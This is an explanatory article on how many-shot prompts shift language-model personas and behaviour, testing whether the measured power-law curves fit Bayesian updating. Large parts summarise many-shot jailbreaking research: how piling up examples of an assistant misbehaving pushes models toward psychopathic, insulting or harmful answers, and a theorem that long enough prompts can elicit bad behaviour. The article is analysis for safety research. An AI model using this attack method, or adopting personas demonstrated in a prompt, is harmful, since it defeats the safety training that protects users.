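# Power laws in many-shot persona and behaviour shifts as evidence for Bayesian updating in language models

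## How examples in a prompt shift a model's behaviour, and what Bayesian updating means

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. Training on a very large body of text sets its internal numbers, called weights. After that, a user can change only the prompt, the text given to the model. If a prompt lists some news sentences, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and ends with an unlabelled sentence, a capable model will usually supply a fitting label. If the labels are topics instead, the same model sorts by topic. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means that the content of the prompt changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Each worked example in the prompt, a question with its answer, is a shot, and n is the number of shots. In a blog post, the Stanford AI Lab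 called the ability mysterious because the models had been trained only to predict text, not to learn from examples.

Shots can also change a model's persona, the consistent set of traits or views that its answers express. When a prompt contains many shots of an assistant answering as a narcissist would, the model's next answer becomes more narcissistic, and this change roughly follows a power law in n. One explanation is that the model learned many characters in training, the shots are evidence about which of them is speaking, and Bayes' rule determines how much each shot should count.

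### Measuring a persona with yes/no questions

The simplest measurements use questionnaires that Perez and colleagues published in 2022. Each persona has 500 statements it would agree with and 500 it would reject. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked the model whether each statement was something it would say, and allowed only Yes or No as an answer. Their personas included psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism, as well as traits that models already tend towards, such as an interest in science.

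Because the statements are evenly split between ones the persona agrees with and ones it rejects, a model that had only learned to answer Yes would match the persona on half the items, which is no better than chance. The format also lets experimenters read the probabilities of the Yes and No tokens directly instead of grading prose. Those probabilities are available even where the model would decline to answer if it wrote freely. Refusals are a problem when experiments rely on written answers. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) collected such answers on 22 of the same personas and had to discard every statement that any of its systems failed to answer validly. However, the Yes/No format measures only what a model endorses, which may not carry over to what the model does in a long task.

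Researchers often report the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the persona-matching answer, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. An answer with probability 0.02 has an NLL of 3.91, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.98 has 0.02, so a lower NLL means the model gives the answer a higher probability. When NLL is averaged over a questionnaire, items where the model gives the matching answer a very low probability raise the average sharply. For example, two items with probabilities 0.9 and 0.01 have a mean NLL of 2.36, while the NLL of their mean probability is only 0.79. A formula can therefore fit mean probabilities well and mean NLLs badly, or the reverse.

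A power law in this setting has the form

NLL = C n^(-α) + K.

Here C sets the height of the curve, the exponent α sets how steeply it falls, and K is a lower limit on the NLL, however many shots are added. When K is zero, taking logarithms gives ln NLL = ln C − α ln n, which is a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes. The values below are invented, with C = 2 and α = 0.5.

| Shots (n) | NLL with K = 0 | Probability of the answer | NLL with K = 0.2 |
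|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 256 | 0.125 | 0.88 | 0.325 |

Without a floor, every fourfold increase in shots halves the NLL. With a floor of 0.2, the NLL falls more slowly, and on log-log axes the line bends towards the horizontal. The formula goes to infinity at n = 0, although a model with an empty prompt has a finite NLL. A bounded power law, C (1 + n/n_c)^(-α) + K, fixes this. It starts at C + K and begins to fall noticeably once n is comparable to the constant n_c.

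### Bayes' rule as addition

Suppose there are only two hypotheses about who is answering: the demonstrated persona c and the model's default character c'. The prior is the probability of each before any shots. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the shots x. The log-odds of c are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of c', and on that scale, as Bigelow and colleagues set it out, Bayes' rule is a sum:

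log [p(c|x) / p(c'|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c')] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c')].

The posterior log-odds, on the left, equal the prior log-odds plus the log-likelihood ratio of the shots. If the shots are independent once the persona is known, this ratio is a sum with one term per shot.

In an invented example, the narcissist starts with a probability of 1 per cent, or log-odds of −4.60. A narcissist gives the demonstrated answers 90 per cent of the time and the default character 30 per cent, so each shot adds ln(0.9/0.3), or 1.10, to the log-odds. The narcissist's probability rises to 45 per cent after four shots, 71 per cent after five and 99.8 per cent after ten. The crossover point N*, where the demonstrated persona becomes the more probable one, is 4.2 shots. N* is higher if the persona starts out less probable, and lower if each shot is stronger evidence for it.

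The probability that a persona is speaking differs from the probability that the next answer matches that persona. In the example, the next answer matches with probability 0.9 if the narcissist is speaking and 0.3 if the default is, and a Bayesian predictor averages these two values, weighted by the posterior. Its probability of a matching answer rises from 31 per cent with no shots to 73 per cent after five, then levels off at 90 per cent, because the narcissist sometimes gives the other answer. One natural reading of the floor K is that it reflects this remaining unpredictability, which in the example is an NLL of about 0.105. Bigelow and colleagues simplify by equating the persona's probability with that of a matching answer, which assumes that the persona always gives the matching answer and the default never does.

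Bayes' rule redistributes probability among existing hypotheses. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) centres a philosophical argument on the fact that conditioning changes the probabilities of a fixed set of events but cannot add a new one. A Bayesian explanation of persona shifts therefore requires that the model learned the relevant characters during training.

### A prompt as evidence about its author

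The reason to think training does so is that the many people who wrote the training text disagree with each other. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, some believe another, B, and the rest believe both. Each article has one author and no label showing that author's type. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten propositions long. To predict an article's next proposition well, a model has to infer the author's type from the earlier ones, and the network appears to have learned to do this. A linear classifier identified the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token.

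Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to commercial assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pre-training (the stage of pure text prediction) teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, refines one of them. On this view, the result is still a probability distribution over possible Assistants. The text of a conversation narrows it further, and a long run of uniform shots counts as overwhelming evidence. Work on persona power laws tests this hypothesis. Its proponents offer it as a useful picture and leave open how much of a model's behaviour it covers.

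### Xie and colleagues' argument

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the general idea a mathematical form. They imagine that each training document begins with a random draw of a concept θ, a hidden variable covering such things as format and the relation between inputs and outputs. A hidden Markov model, which is a random process that moves between unobserved states and emits tokens as it goes, then produces the text according to θ. They also assume that the language model fits this process exactly. The model's response to a prompt must then be

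p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt) dθ,

and the second factor under the integral is a posterior over concepts. Given the assumption of an exact fit, this step is close to a tautology. Any perfect predictor of such a mixture satisfies the equation, whatever goes on inside it.

The hard part of the proof is handling prompts, which do not look like training documents. A biography gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A prompt that lists names and nationalities goes from "German" straight to the next person's name, which is improbable under every concept and adds noise to the inference. Xie and colleagues show that the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, is exp(n r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If each example gives more evidence for the right concept than the joins between examples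 can obscure, r tends to a negative number and the wrong concept's relative weight goes to zero as n grows. In that limit, the model's top answer is the best one available. The theorem covers only the limit, so it neither assumes nor implies a power law.

Besides the exact fit, the proof requires the prompt's concept to belong to the family used in training, with a prior above zero. Xie and colleagues tested how much this structure matters by training small networks on synthetic text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It stayed flat when the training text came from a single concept, and in-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts outside the training family, as expected with a prior of zero. Real models may be less limited. The Stanford AI Lab post describes a model that learned an artificial task, pairing sports with animals and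 vegetables with sports, almost perfectly from examples. The post suggests that models can combine familiar pieces into a concept they have never seen as a whole. This is possible, but it makes the set of hypotheses much harder to specify.

The exact-fit assumption also hides how differently two models can use a prompt even when they match the training distribution about equally well. In one of the synthetic settings, a 12-layer transformer (the architecture behind current language models) had a loss of 1.33 on held-out text, and a recurrent network had a loss of 1.35. With 64 examples in the prompt, however, the transformer was 81 per cent accurate and the recurrent network 96 per cent.

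The requirement that the concept be familiar is easier to grant for personas than for artificial tasks. Narcissists, for example, certainly wrote some of the training text or appear in it. But Xie and colleagues' proof covers only pure text prediction, and Bigelow and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that had been through post-training. Marks and colleagues address this mismatch by treating post-training as more evidence about the Assistant, though this is still a conjecture.

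### Three claims under one name

Calling a model "Bayesian" can mean that its curve has a certain shape, that its predictions are coherent, or that it computes a posterior. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

The curve claim is that behaviour plotted against n has the form a Bayesian learner would produce. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) write down priors and likelihoods for a set of tasks, derive a formula for the curve and fit it to data. A good fit is informative, but a program that does no Bayesian updating could also produce one. For example, a program could count the shots in its prompt and raise the probability of narcissistic answers by the formula of the worked example above. Its curve would match the Bayesian one exactly, but because it doesn't use the content of the shots, it would also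 shift towards narcissism after fifty shots of modest answers.

The coherence claim is that a model's predictions fit together as the rules of probability require. When the order of examples carries no information, a coherent predictor gives every ordering the same joint probability, a property called exchangeability. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use de Finetti's theorem to connect exchangeability with Bayesian updating. Under mild conditions, one can rewrite any exchangeable set of predictions as a prior over some hidden parameter combined with a likelihood. They also derive a necessary condition, the martingale property. Suppose a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to invent the rest. Averaged over many such inventions, the forecast for the next patient must equal the original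 forecast, because the invented patients contain no new information. De Finetti's theorem guarantees only that some prior exists, not that the hidden parameter is a persona, so a model could be perfectly coherent and still not fit a formula with two characters.

In Xie and colleagues' synthetic experiments, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent. Even an exact Bayesian would show some sensitivity to order, because neighbouring examples in a prompt are not independent under the training distribution. The effect is therefore not necessarily a sign of incoherence.

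The mechanism claim is that something inside the network encodes the posterior and that the network uses it to choose its answers. Calculating the posterior exactly would produce coherence, but coherence can also arise without that calculation. Reading information out of a network is not enough to establish the claim. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) used a model's internal activations to predict, before the model answered, whether its answer would be truthful. The predictions were no better than chance at the fixed instruction and were most accurate once the model had processed the whole question. This is consistent with a model that infers a truthful or untruthful speaker, but it might also reflect the topic of the question, as the paper acknowledges.

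Wu gives a minimal case in which a system holds the correct posterior but does not use it. Two systems are given the same example, update the same internal register to the correct posterior, and report it correctly when asked. One uses the register to classify new inputs, while the other does not and misclassifies every input in half of the possible cases. Testing their reported probabilities cannot distinguish the two systems, but intervening on the internal state can. Andreas intervened in this way with the toy encyclopedia. When he set the network's starting state to the average for type-A authors, 89 per cent of its output consisted of type-A propositions.

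## The measured curves: behaviour against number of examples

Most of the curves that a Bayesian theory of persona shifts has to explain come from one 2024 paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, by Anil, Durmus and colleagues. They gave language models prompts containing up to a few hundred examples, or shots, of an assistant misbehaving, and measured how likely the model was to misbehave in its next answer. Jailbreaking a model means getting it to do something that its safety training suppresses. They tested Mistral 7B, Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2 70B, which were leading models at the time. The behaviours ranged from one-word answers on persona questionnaires to insulting replies and long answers to requests that a model should refuse.

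### How Anil and colleagues measured the shift

The quantity they plotted is an expected NLL:

NLL(n) = E[−log P(a* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q*)].

Here q₁, a₁ up to qₙ, aₙ are the questions and answers of the n shots, q* is a new question, and a* is an answer to it that shows the demonstrated behaviour. E is the average over random choices of the shots and the new question. In most of the experiments, the shots and the new question came from the same dataset. Anil and colleagues fitted the power law C n^(-α) + K to these averages and reported that it holds for every behaviour they tested.

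Two details of the procedure affect how to read the curves. First, an answer's NLL is the sum over all its tokens, so a paragraph can have an NLL in the hundreds while a Yes or No rarely has one above ten. Second, the answers scored at different values of n largely overlap. This reduces the scatter between points but adds some bias, and it makes a smooth curve weaker evidence than it would be if the measurements were independent. The plots also have no error bars. Anil and colleagues explain that, with a fixed computing budget, they preferred showing the same trend on many datasets to measuring one precisely.

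On the psychopathy questionnaire, all five models gave the persona-matching answer nearly 100 per cent of the time by about 128 shots. Claude 2.0 did the same for narcissism, Machiavellianism, a desire to acquire resources and the view that ends justify means. Claude 2.0 also insulted the user half the time after about 8 shots of insulting replies, and more than 90 per cent of the time after 256.

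Counts like these can suggest a threshold. When the requests concerned deception, Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer 0.4 per cent of the time at four shots, 18 per cent at 32 and 73 per cent at 205. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a shorter account of the same study, describes harmful answers as becoming more likely once the number of shots passes a certain point. The NLL curves can be explained without a threshold, and harmful answers can appear suddenly in the counts even while NLL declines steadily. If the probability of an answer rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the NLL falls, but a few hundred sampled answers would almost certainly not show the change.

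### Benign tasks, model size and dialogue labels

Anil and colleagues also found that NLL falls roughly as a power law on six datasets unrelated to harm, including TriviaQA (general knowledge), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and CREAK (true-or-false statements that need common sense). They used the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0. The power law is therefore not limited to persona shifts, which they take as some evidence that misbehaviour in long prompts comes from ordinary in-context learning.

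A Bayesian can argue that shots identify a task in the same way as they identify a character, as Xie and colleagues assume in their theory. But a model that gets better at trivia has not obviously changed character, so a power law alone can't show that a model is inferring a persona.

Anil and colleagues found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer shots to reach a given probability and tended to have larger exponents. Changing the speaker labels in the dialogue shifted the intercept C substantially but hardly changed the exponent α. They reported the same pattern for fine-tuning, which a later section covers.

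How much a change in C matters depends on α. When K is zero, the number of shots needed to bring the NLL down to some level L is

n = (C/L)^(1/α).

In an illustrative calculation, raising C by 10 per cent multiplies this number by 3.3 if α is 0.08, but by only 1.06 if α is 1.7. Exponents of both sizes can plausibly be read from Anil and colleagues' plots.

### How strong the evidence for a power law is

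Anil and colleagues plotted their fits without listing the exponents, but the plots' axes allow rough estimates. If a curve runs from the top of the labelled NLL range to the bottom, its average slope on log-log axes is the logarithm of the ratio of the two NLLs divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the two shot numbers. The last column below gives these estimates, which are not published results. A curve that covers only part of the NLL range has a smaller slope.

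| Behaviour | Shots | Labelled NLL range | Average slope over the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy questionnaire, five models | 2 to 128 | 10 to 0.0001 | 2.8 |
| Five persona questionnaires | 2 to 128 | 10 to 0.001 | 2.2 |
| Psychopathy questionnaire, older model family | 4 to 128 | 1 to 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Insulting replies | 2 to 32 | 140 to 120 | 0.06 |
| Requests a model should refuse | 1 to 64 | 560 to 400 | 0.08 |

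The evidence for a power law is weak for the long answers in the last two rows, because almost any function that falls slowly would look straight on a log-log plot. If a curve falls from 560 at one shot to 400 at 64, a power law with no floor passes through 473 at eight shots. A function that drops by the same amount with every doubling of n, which is not a power law, passes through 480. The difference is 1.4 per cent, too small to see by eye without error bars. The exponent is also poorly determined. If the floor K is 300 instead of zero, the exponent for the same end points is 0.23 instead of 0.08, and the curve passes through 461 at eight shots.

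The NLL of a long answer is also an odd measure of behaviour, because it is computed on one particular text and mostly reflects the choice of words. At eight shots Claude 2.0 insulted the user half the time, yet the NLL of the specific insults in the dataset was still above 100. A shift from politeness to rudeness may depend on the first few tokens, so it makes up only a small part of that total. The slopes are therefore limited evidence about a change of persona, even if the measurements are correct.

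One-word persona answers give a much better test, because the answer is itself the behaviour and the NLL falls by several orders of magnitude. If the NLL fell from 1 at two shots to 0.001 at 128, a power law would pass through 0.03 at 16 shots, a function with a fixed drop per doubling through 0.50, and an exponential through 0.46. Even a rough plot would show the gap of about fifteenfold between the power law and the other two. Anil and colleagues state that the curves for all five models become straight on the log-log plot "with enough shots", so they may bend at the start. Where they are straight, the persona curves rule out many alternatives that the free-text curves cannot.

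However, much of that evidence lies at the far end of the curve. An NLL of 0.001 corresponds to a probability of 99.90 per cent, and 0.0001 to 99.99 per cent, so a difference too small to detect by counting answers spans a full order of magnitude on the vertical axis. Averages this low are also sensitive to outliers. If one statement in a thousand is so ambiguous that the model gives the matching answer a probability of only 37 per cent, that statement alone adds 0.001 to the mean.

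### Whether the exponent exceeds 1

A persona curve has an average exponent above 1 if its NLL falls by a factor of more than 64 between 2 and 128 shots. A hundredfold fall gives an exponent of 1.1, and a thousandfold fall gives 1.7. Since the axes for Claude 2.0 and the other models of its time extend down to 0.001 and 0.0001, the steepest curves very probably have exponents above 1. The older model family in the table seems to have shallower curves, with an average exponent nearer 0.7. The exponent appears to vary between models on the same questionnaire, from below 1 to above it.

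Under Bayes' rule, evidence for a persona should grow in proportion to the number of shots N if every shot is equally informative. To reconcile this with the measured power law, Bigelow and colleagues assume instead that the contribution of the n-th shot shrinks as n^(−α). For α below 1, the contributions sum to roughly N^(1−α)/(1−α). The evidence then grows more slowly than the number of shots but without limit, so enough shots can overcome any prior above zero.

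When α is above 1, the same sum approaches a finite total. At α = 1.7, infinitely many shots would together contribute only about 2.05 times as much as the first shot. A persona with a low enough prior could then never overtake the default character, however long the prompt. The factor 1/(1−α) in the formula also becomes negative, which makes no sense for a sum of positive terms.

This problem does not invalidate Bigelow and colleagues' fits, because they treat α as a free parameter and fit it to probabilities, so it need not equal the slope of an NLL plot. However, their justification takes its discount from the power law that Anil and colleagues measured, and that step is invalid for questionnaires on which the measured exponent is above 1.

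### The bounded power law and the joint law

The plain power law fits the first few shots poorly on the psychopathy questionnaire. Anil and colleagues therefore tried the bounded form, C (1 + n/n_c)^(-α) + K, on several sizes of the older model family, and it fit the curves well even at small n. When n is much larger than n_c, the formula becomes an ordinary power law with the same exponent.

At smaller n, the apparent exponent varies with n. With K at zero, the slope of the bounded law on log-log axes is α n/(n + n_c). For α = 1.7 and n_c = 10 (invented values), it is 0.28 at two shots, 0.85 at ten and 1.55 at a hundred. An exponent estimated from the early part of a curve can therefore be far too low, and the average slopes in the table may understate the slopes at large n.

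The bounded law's better fit is less impressive than it looks, because the law has four parameters instead of three and includes the plain law as a limiting case in which n_c becomes very small. It can fit the data used for fitting worse than the plain law only if the fitting procedure fails to find the best parameter values. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameter may explain the better fit, and Arora and colleagues point out that Anil and colleagues gave no theoretical reason for the law's form.

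Arora and colleagues also ran a stricter test on small models trained on synthetic text. They fitted each formula to the first 5 per cent of a curve and used it to predict the rest. The typical error, as a fraction of the mean probability, was 0.114 for the bounded law and 0.062 for the plain law. With so few points, the bounded law's extra parameter made its forecasts worse.

In place of the floor K, Anil and colleagues next put a term that depends on model size. Writing M for the number of parameters in the model, their joint law is

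NLL(n, M) = C_n (1 + n/n_c)^(-α_n) + C_M (1 + M/M_c)^(-α_M).

The paper reports that a formula with one set of six constants for all model sizes fits results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for models of up to 52 billion parameters. One can use the formula to work out how many more examples a small model needs to match a large one.

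The joint law did not fit the results on the psychopathy questionnaire. Anil and colleagues do not explain why, but a possible reason is that the law keeps the gap in NLL between two model sizes the same at every n. A constant gap is possible on a hard mathematics problem, where the smaller model stays worse however many examples it has. On a yes/no questionnaire, small and large models may all become almost certain of the matching answer, which would close the gap.

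The law also uses the same exponent for every model size, whereas larger models had larger exponents in Anil and colleagues' other experiments. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the datasets and model families differ, but they don't establish a general rule for how model size affects the curve.

### Replications on newer models

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, repeated the free-text measurements on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 0 to 48 shots and 100 test answers at each step. They plotted the logarithm of the average NLL per token and again found that it fell along a straight line. The line was very shallow, with a slope for insulting replies of −0.013 (confidence interval ±0.001), apparently for each doubling of n. That corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.02 if their logarithm is natural and 0.04 if it is base 10 (a conversion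 they do not give). The interval improves on plots without error bars because it shows how precisely the data determine the slope, but it provides little evidence about whether a straight line is the right curve.

The persona questionnaire results have been replicated more thoroughly. Arora and colleagues fitted the plain and bounded laws to psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism curves from seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. The bounded law had the smaller error on all twelve Llama curves. For the largest model, its errors were 0.8 to 1.3 per cent of the mean probability, against 1.4 to 1.8 per cent for the plain law. On the nine Gemma curves, the two laws fitted almost equally well, with errors of 7 to 10 per cent.

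These errors are measured in probabilities, though. When the probability is near 1, a formula can match it closely and still miss the NLL by a factor of ten. The fits therefore confirm how persona adoption proceeds overall in newer models, including a flat start, but they do not test the long straight tail that made Anil and colleagues' persona curves persuasive.

Bigelow and colleagues' replication has a similar limit. They measured the probability of the persona-matching answer at 25 values of n between 0 and 128, averaging over 100 random sequences of shots at each value. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the probability changed slowly at first, rose quickly around 50 per cent and then levelled off. The larger Llama 3.1 70B began to match the personas after only a few shots. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that larger models need fewer shots, but a higher starting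 probability could produce the same result without a larger exponent.

The choice of datasets also favours a clean curve. Bigelow and colleagues picked tasks on which they expected the models to start low and reach nearly 100 per cent within 128 shots. Their results show how persona adoption progresses when it succeeds, but not how often it succeeds.

All these replications used open models released in 2024, so they don't show whether the models of late 2026 follow the same curves. A more recent paper, *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a large effect of examples but did not measure how it grows with n. It studied emergent misalignment, in which examples of narrow bad behaviour change a model's answers to unrelated questions. On one susceptible Gemini model, presenting harmful answers as demonstrations raised the rate of misaligned answers by 30 to 32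 percentage points. The effect depended strongly on the model, and it did not occur when the prompt presented the same harmful content in other ways.

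## What curve an ideal Bayesian learner would produce

The shape of an ideal Bayesian learner's curve depends on which hypotheses it starts with and how it spreads its prior over them, not on Bayes' rule alone. A learner choosing between two known characters produces an exponential fall in NLL, while one estimating an unknown rate produces a power law with an exponent of exactly 1. Richer sets of hypotheses can give exponents below or above 1. The worked examples use invented parameters, so their numbers are illustrative, not published results.

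### Two fixed personas

Suppose the demonstrated persona starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 against the default character, and each shot doubles its odds. After n shots the odds are 2^n/1,000. The log-odds rise along a straight line, starting at −6.91 and gaining 0.69 per shot, and the persona's probability is

p(n) = 1 / (1 + 1,000 × 2^(-n)).

The persona's probability follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that passes 50 per cent at the crossover point of 9.97 shots. Its NLL after n shots is ln(1 + 1,000 × 2^(-n)). Once 1,000 × 2^(-n) is small, the NLL is almost equal to it, so each further shot roughly halves the NLL.

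| Shots (n) | Probability of the persona | NLL of the persona | Slope on log-log axes | NLL of a matching answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.47 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 50.6% | 0.68 | 5.0 | 0.28 |
| 15 | 97.0% | 0.030 | 10.2 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.00095 | 13.9 | 0.00048 |

The slope column gives the exponent read off the curve at each point, ignoring the minus sign. A power law has the same slope everywhere, but here the slope grows roughly in proportion to n, so the curve eventually bends below any straight line. A bounded power law also starts flat and then steepens, but its slope levels off at α, so the two curves are easiest to tell apart in the tail, where the NLL is very small.

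The last column is closer to what experiments measure. Each shot doubles the odds because, in this example, the persona always gives the matching answer and the default gives it half the time. The NLL of a matching answer therefore starts at 0.69, not 6.91, but it also ends in an exponential fall. Arora and colleagues derive the general formula for any fixed list of personas, assuming that all the shots are identical:

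p(match after n shots) = Σ ρ_m P_m^(n+1) / Σ ρ_m P_m^n.

Here ρ_m is the prior of persona m, P_m is the probability that it gives the demonstrated answer, and the sums run over all the personas. The posterior concentrates on the persona with the highest P_m, and the weight of the next-best persona relative to it shrinks by the same factor with every shot. Adding personas therefore doesn't produce a power law in the long run, although a mixture of fast and slow exponentials can look like one for a while, as can an average over different prompts. The NLL approaches −ln P_m for the persona with the highest P_m, so an NLL of 0.001 requires a persona that gives the demonstrated answer at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

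Changing the prior moves the log-odds line up or down, which moves the whole curve sideways. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000 instead of 1 to 1,000, the crossover comes at 19.9 shots, and reaching any other probability also takes ten extra shots. That doubles the number needed if it was ten before, but adds only 1% if it was a thousand. In a power law without a floor, raising the intercept C instead multiplies the required number of shots by a fixed factor.

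The Bayesian model also links the speed of the change to its starting point. Before any shots, the probability of a matching answer is roughly the default character's rate. If that rate is 2 per cent and the persona always matches, each shot multiplies the odds by 50, and prior odds of 1 to 1,000 give a crossover after 1.8 shots. A crossover at ten shots would require prior odds of about 1 to 10^17. Language models that start low and change slowly, as several did in the experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, are therefore hard to explain with two personas and independent shots. The law that Arora and colleagues fit to data avoids this problem by including a multiplier κ, which allows a shot to count for less than one unit of evidence.

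### Wolf and colleagues' theorem

When every shot adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, enough shots will overcome any prior above zero. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, built a theorem about misbehaviour on this fact. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture

P = w P₋ + (1 − w) P₊,

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component with prior w and P₊ a well-behaved one. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (bad) and +1 (good).

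The theorem has four premises:

- The mixture gives the model's probabilities for whole sequences of sentences exactly.
- The prior w is above zero.
- In text that comes from P₋, each new sentence adds on average more than β to the log-odds of P₋, however much text came before.
- The average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt.

Given these premises, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the model's average score for its next sentence below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

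(1/β) [ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4].

The proof starts from the average log-likelihood ratio of n sentences from P₋. If this average exceeds βn, at least one such text has a log ratio above βn. After that text, the weight on P₊ is at most e^(−βn)/w. Scores are bounded, so a component with almost no weight has almost no effect on the average score. With w at 1 in 1,000, β at ln 2 and ε at 0.01, the formula gives 18.6 sentences. Lowering w to 1 in 1,000,000 adds ten more, the same sideways shift as before.

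The paper's abstract states the result for any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of showing, but the premises support only a narrower claim. For example, a model could insult the user in 0.1 per cent of its sentences, at random and regardless of the prompt, so that no prompt would make insults more likely. This model has no ill-behaved component with a fixed prior, because the probability of an unbroken run of insults shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The theorem therefore applies only if the bad behaviour belongs to something like a persona, which is the hypothesis that the many-shot curves are supposed to test.

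Wolf and colleagues also estimated the parameters for Llama models on behaviours such as agreeableness. They couldn't extract the components of a real model, so they substituted copies fine-tuned to express each behaviour. The estimates were between 18 and 30 for ln(1/w) and between 5 and 20 per sentence for β. For one chat model, the ratio of the two implied a crossover after about three sentences. A sentence can easily carry that much evidence because its wording and style also count. These values do not transfer to persona questionnaires, because a one-word answer carries far less evidence.

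An appendix to the paper relaxes the third premise and lets the evidence from the n-th sentence shrink as n^(−η), with η below 1, much as Bigelow and colleagues assume for shots. The log-odds still grow without limit, but only as n^(1−η), and the persona's NLL eventually falls as exp(−c n^(1−η)) for some constant c. This decay is slower than exponential, but on log-log axes the curve still eventually drops below every straight line. For the NLL to follow a power law, the log-odds must grow only as α ln n, so the n-th shot adds about α/n.

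### An unknown rate of matching answers

Evidence shrinks in this way when the learner does not have a short list of characters. Suppose it assumes only that the speaker gives persona-matching answers at some fixed rate θ, anywhere between 0 and 1. A Beta(a, b) prior, with density proportional to θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1), is a common way to describe uncertainty about θ. It has the same effect as having already seen a answers that match and b that don't.

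A speaker with rate θ gives n matching answers in a row with probability θ^n. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood simply replaces a with a + n. The probability that the next answer matches is the mean of the new distribution:

p(n) = (a + n) / (a + b + n).

The probability of a mismatch is b/(a + b + n), and when this is small the NLL is almost equal to it. One can rewrite the expression as

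b/(a + b) × (1 + n/(a + b))^(-1),

which is a bounded power law with α = 1, n_c = a + b and K = 0. With a = 1 and b = 99, the learner starts out expecting a matching answer 1 per cent of the time.

| Shots (n) | Probability of a match | Exact NLL | Bounded power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 98 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0.094 | 0.090 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |

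The bounded power law fits the tail well but is far too low at the start, where the approximation behind it fails. This learner needs nearly 99,000 shots to bring the NLL down to 0.001, compared with 20 in the earlier example with two personas.

In the Beta model, doubling the prior parameter b doubles the NLL at large n and leaves the exponent at 1. Changing the speaker labels had much the same effect in Anil and colleagues' experiments. The model therefore gives some support to reading the intercept as a prior, though the two-persona curve has no intercept in this sense.

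The model cannot produce the steepest persona curves, though. The slope of its exact NLL on log-log axes is always below n/(a + n), and so below 1. It can start at a 1 per cent probability of a match and reach an NLL of 0.001 at 128 shots only if a is about 0.0013 and b is about 0.128. With a prior this weak, a single shot would raise the probability of a match from 1 to 89 per cent.

### The general result for d unknown parameters

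An exponent of 1 is typical of a much wider class of Bayesian learners. Suppose the hypotheses form a smooth family with d adjustable parameters, and the shots come from one member of the family. The learner's excess loss is its average NLL minus the average NLL of someone who knows the true parameters. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, note that a Bayesian's excess loss, summed over all the shots so far, equals the mutual information between the parameters and the shots, which is how much the shots reveal about the parameters.

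With n noisy examples, a learner can typically determine each parameter to within a distance proportional to 1/√n. Narrowing one parameter down this far takes about ½ ln n of information, so d parameters take (d/2) ln n. The excess loss on the next shot is the rate at which this total grows, which is

d/(2n).

Clarke and Barron proved the logarithmic growth in 1990 under smoothness conditions, and Haussler and Opper later bounded the accumulated loss for other classes of hypotheses. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby treat the learning curve as the derivative of this information in *Predictability, complexity and learning* (2001). They argue that the same law can hold when the examples depend on one another, as neighbouring shots in a prompt may. To leading order, the result does not depend on the prior.

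For a speaker who gives matching answers 90 per cent of the time, d is 1. The floor K is 0.325, the average NLL over the speaker's mixture of answers, and the excess is about 0.01 after 50 shots and about 0.001 after 500. If every shot matches, the true rate is 1, which is at the edge of the range, so the smoothness conditions fail. The exponent is still 1, but the coefficient is b instead of ½, which is why the prior still affects the tail of the Beta curve.

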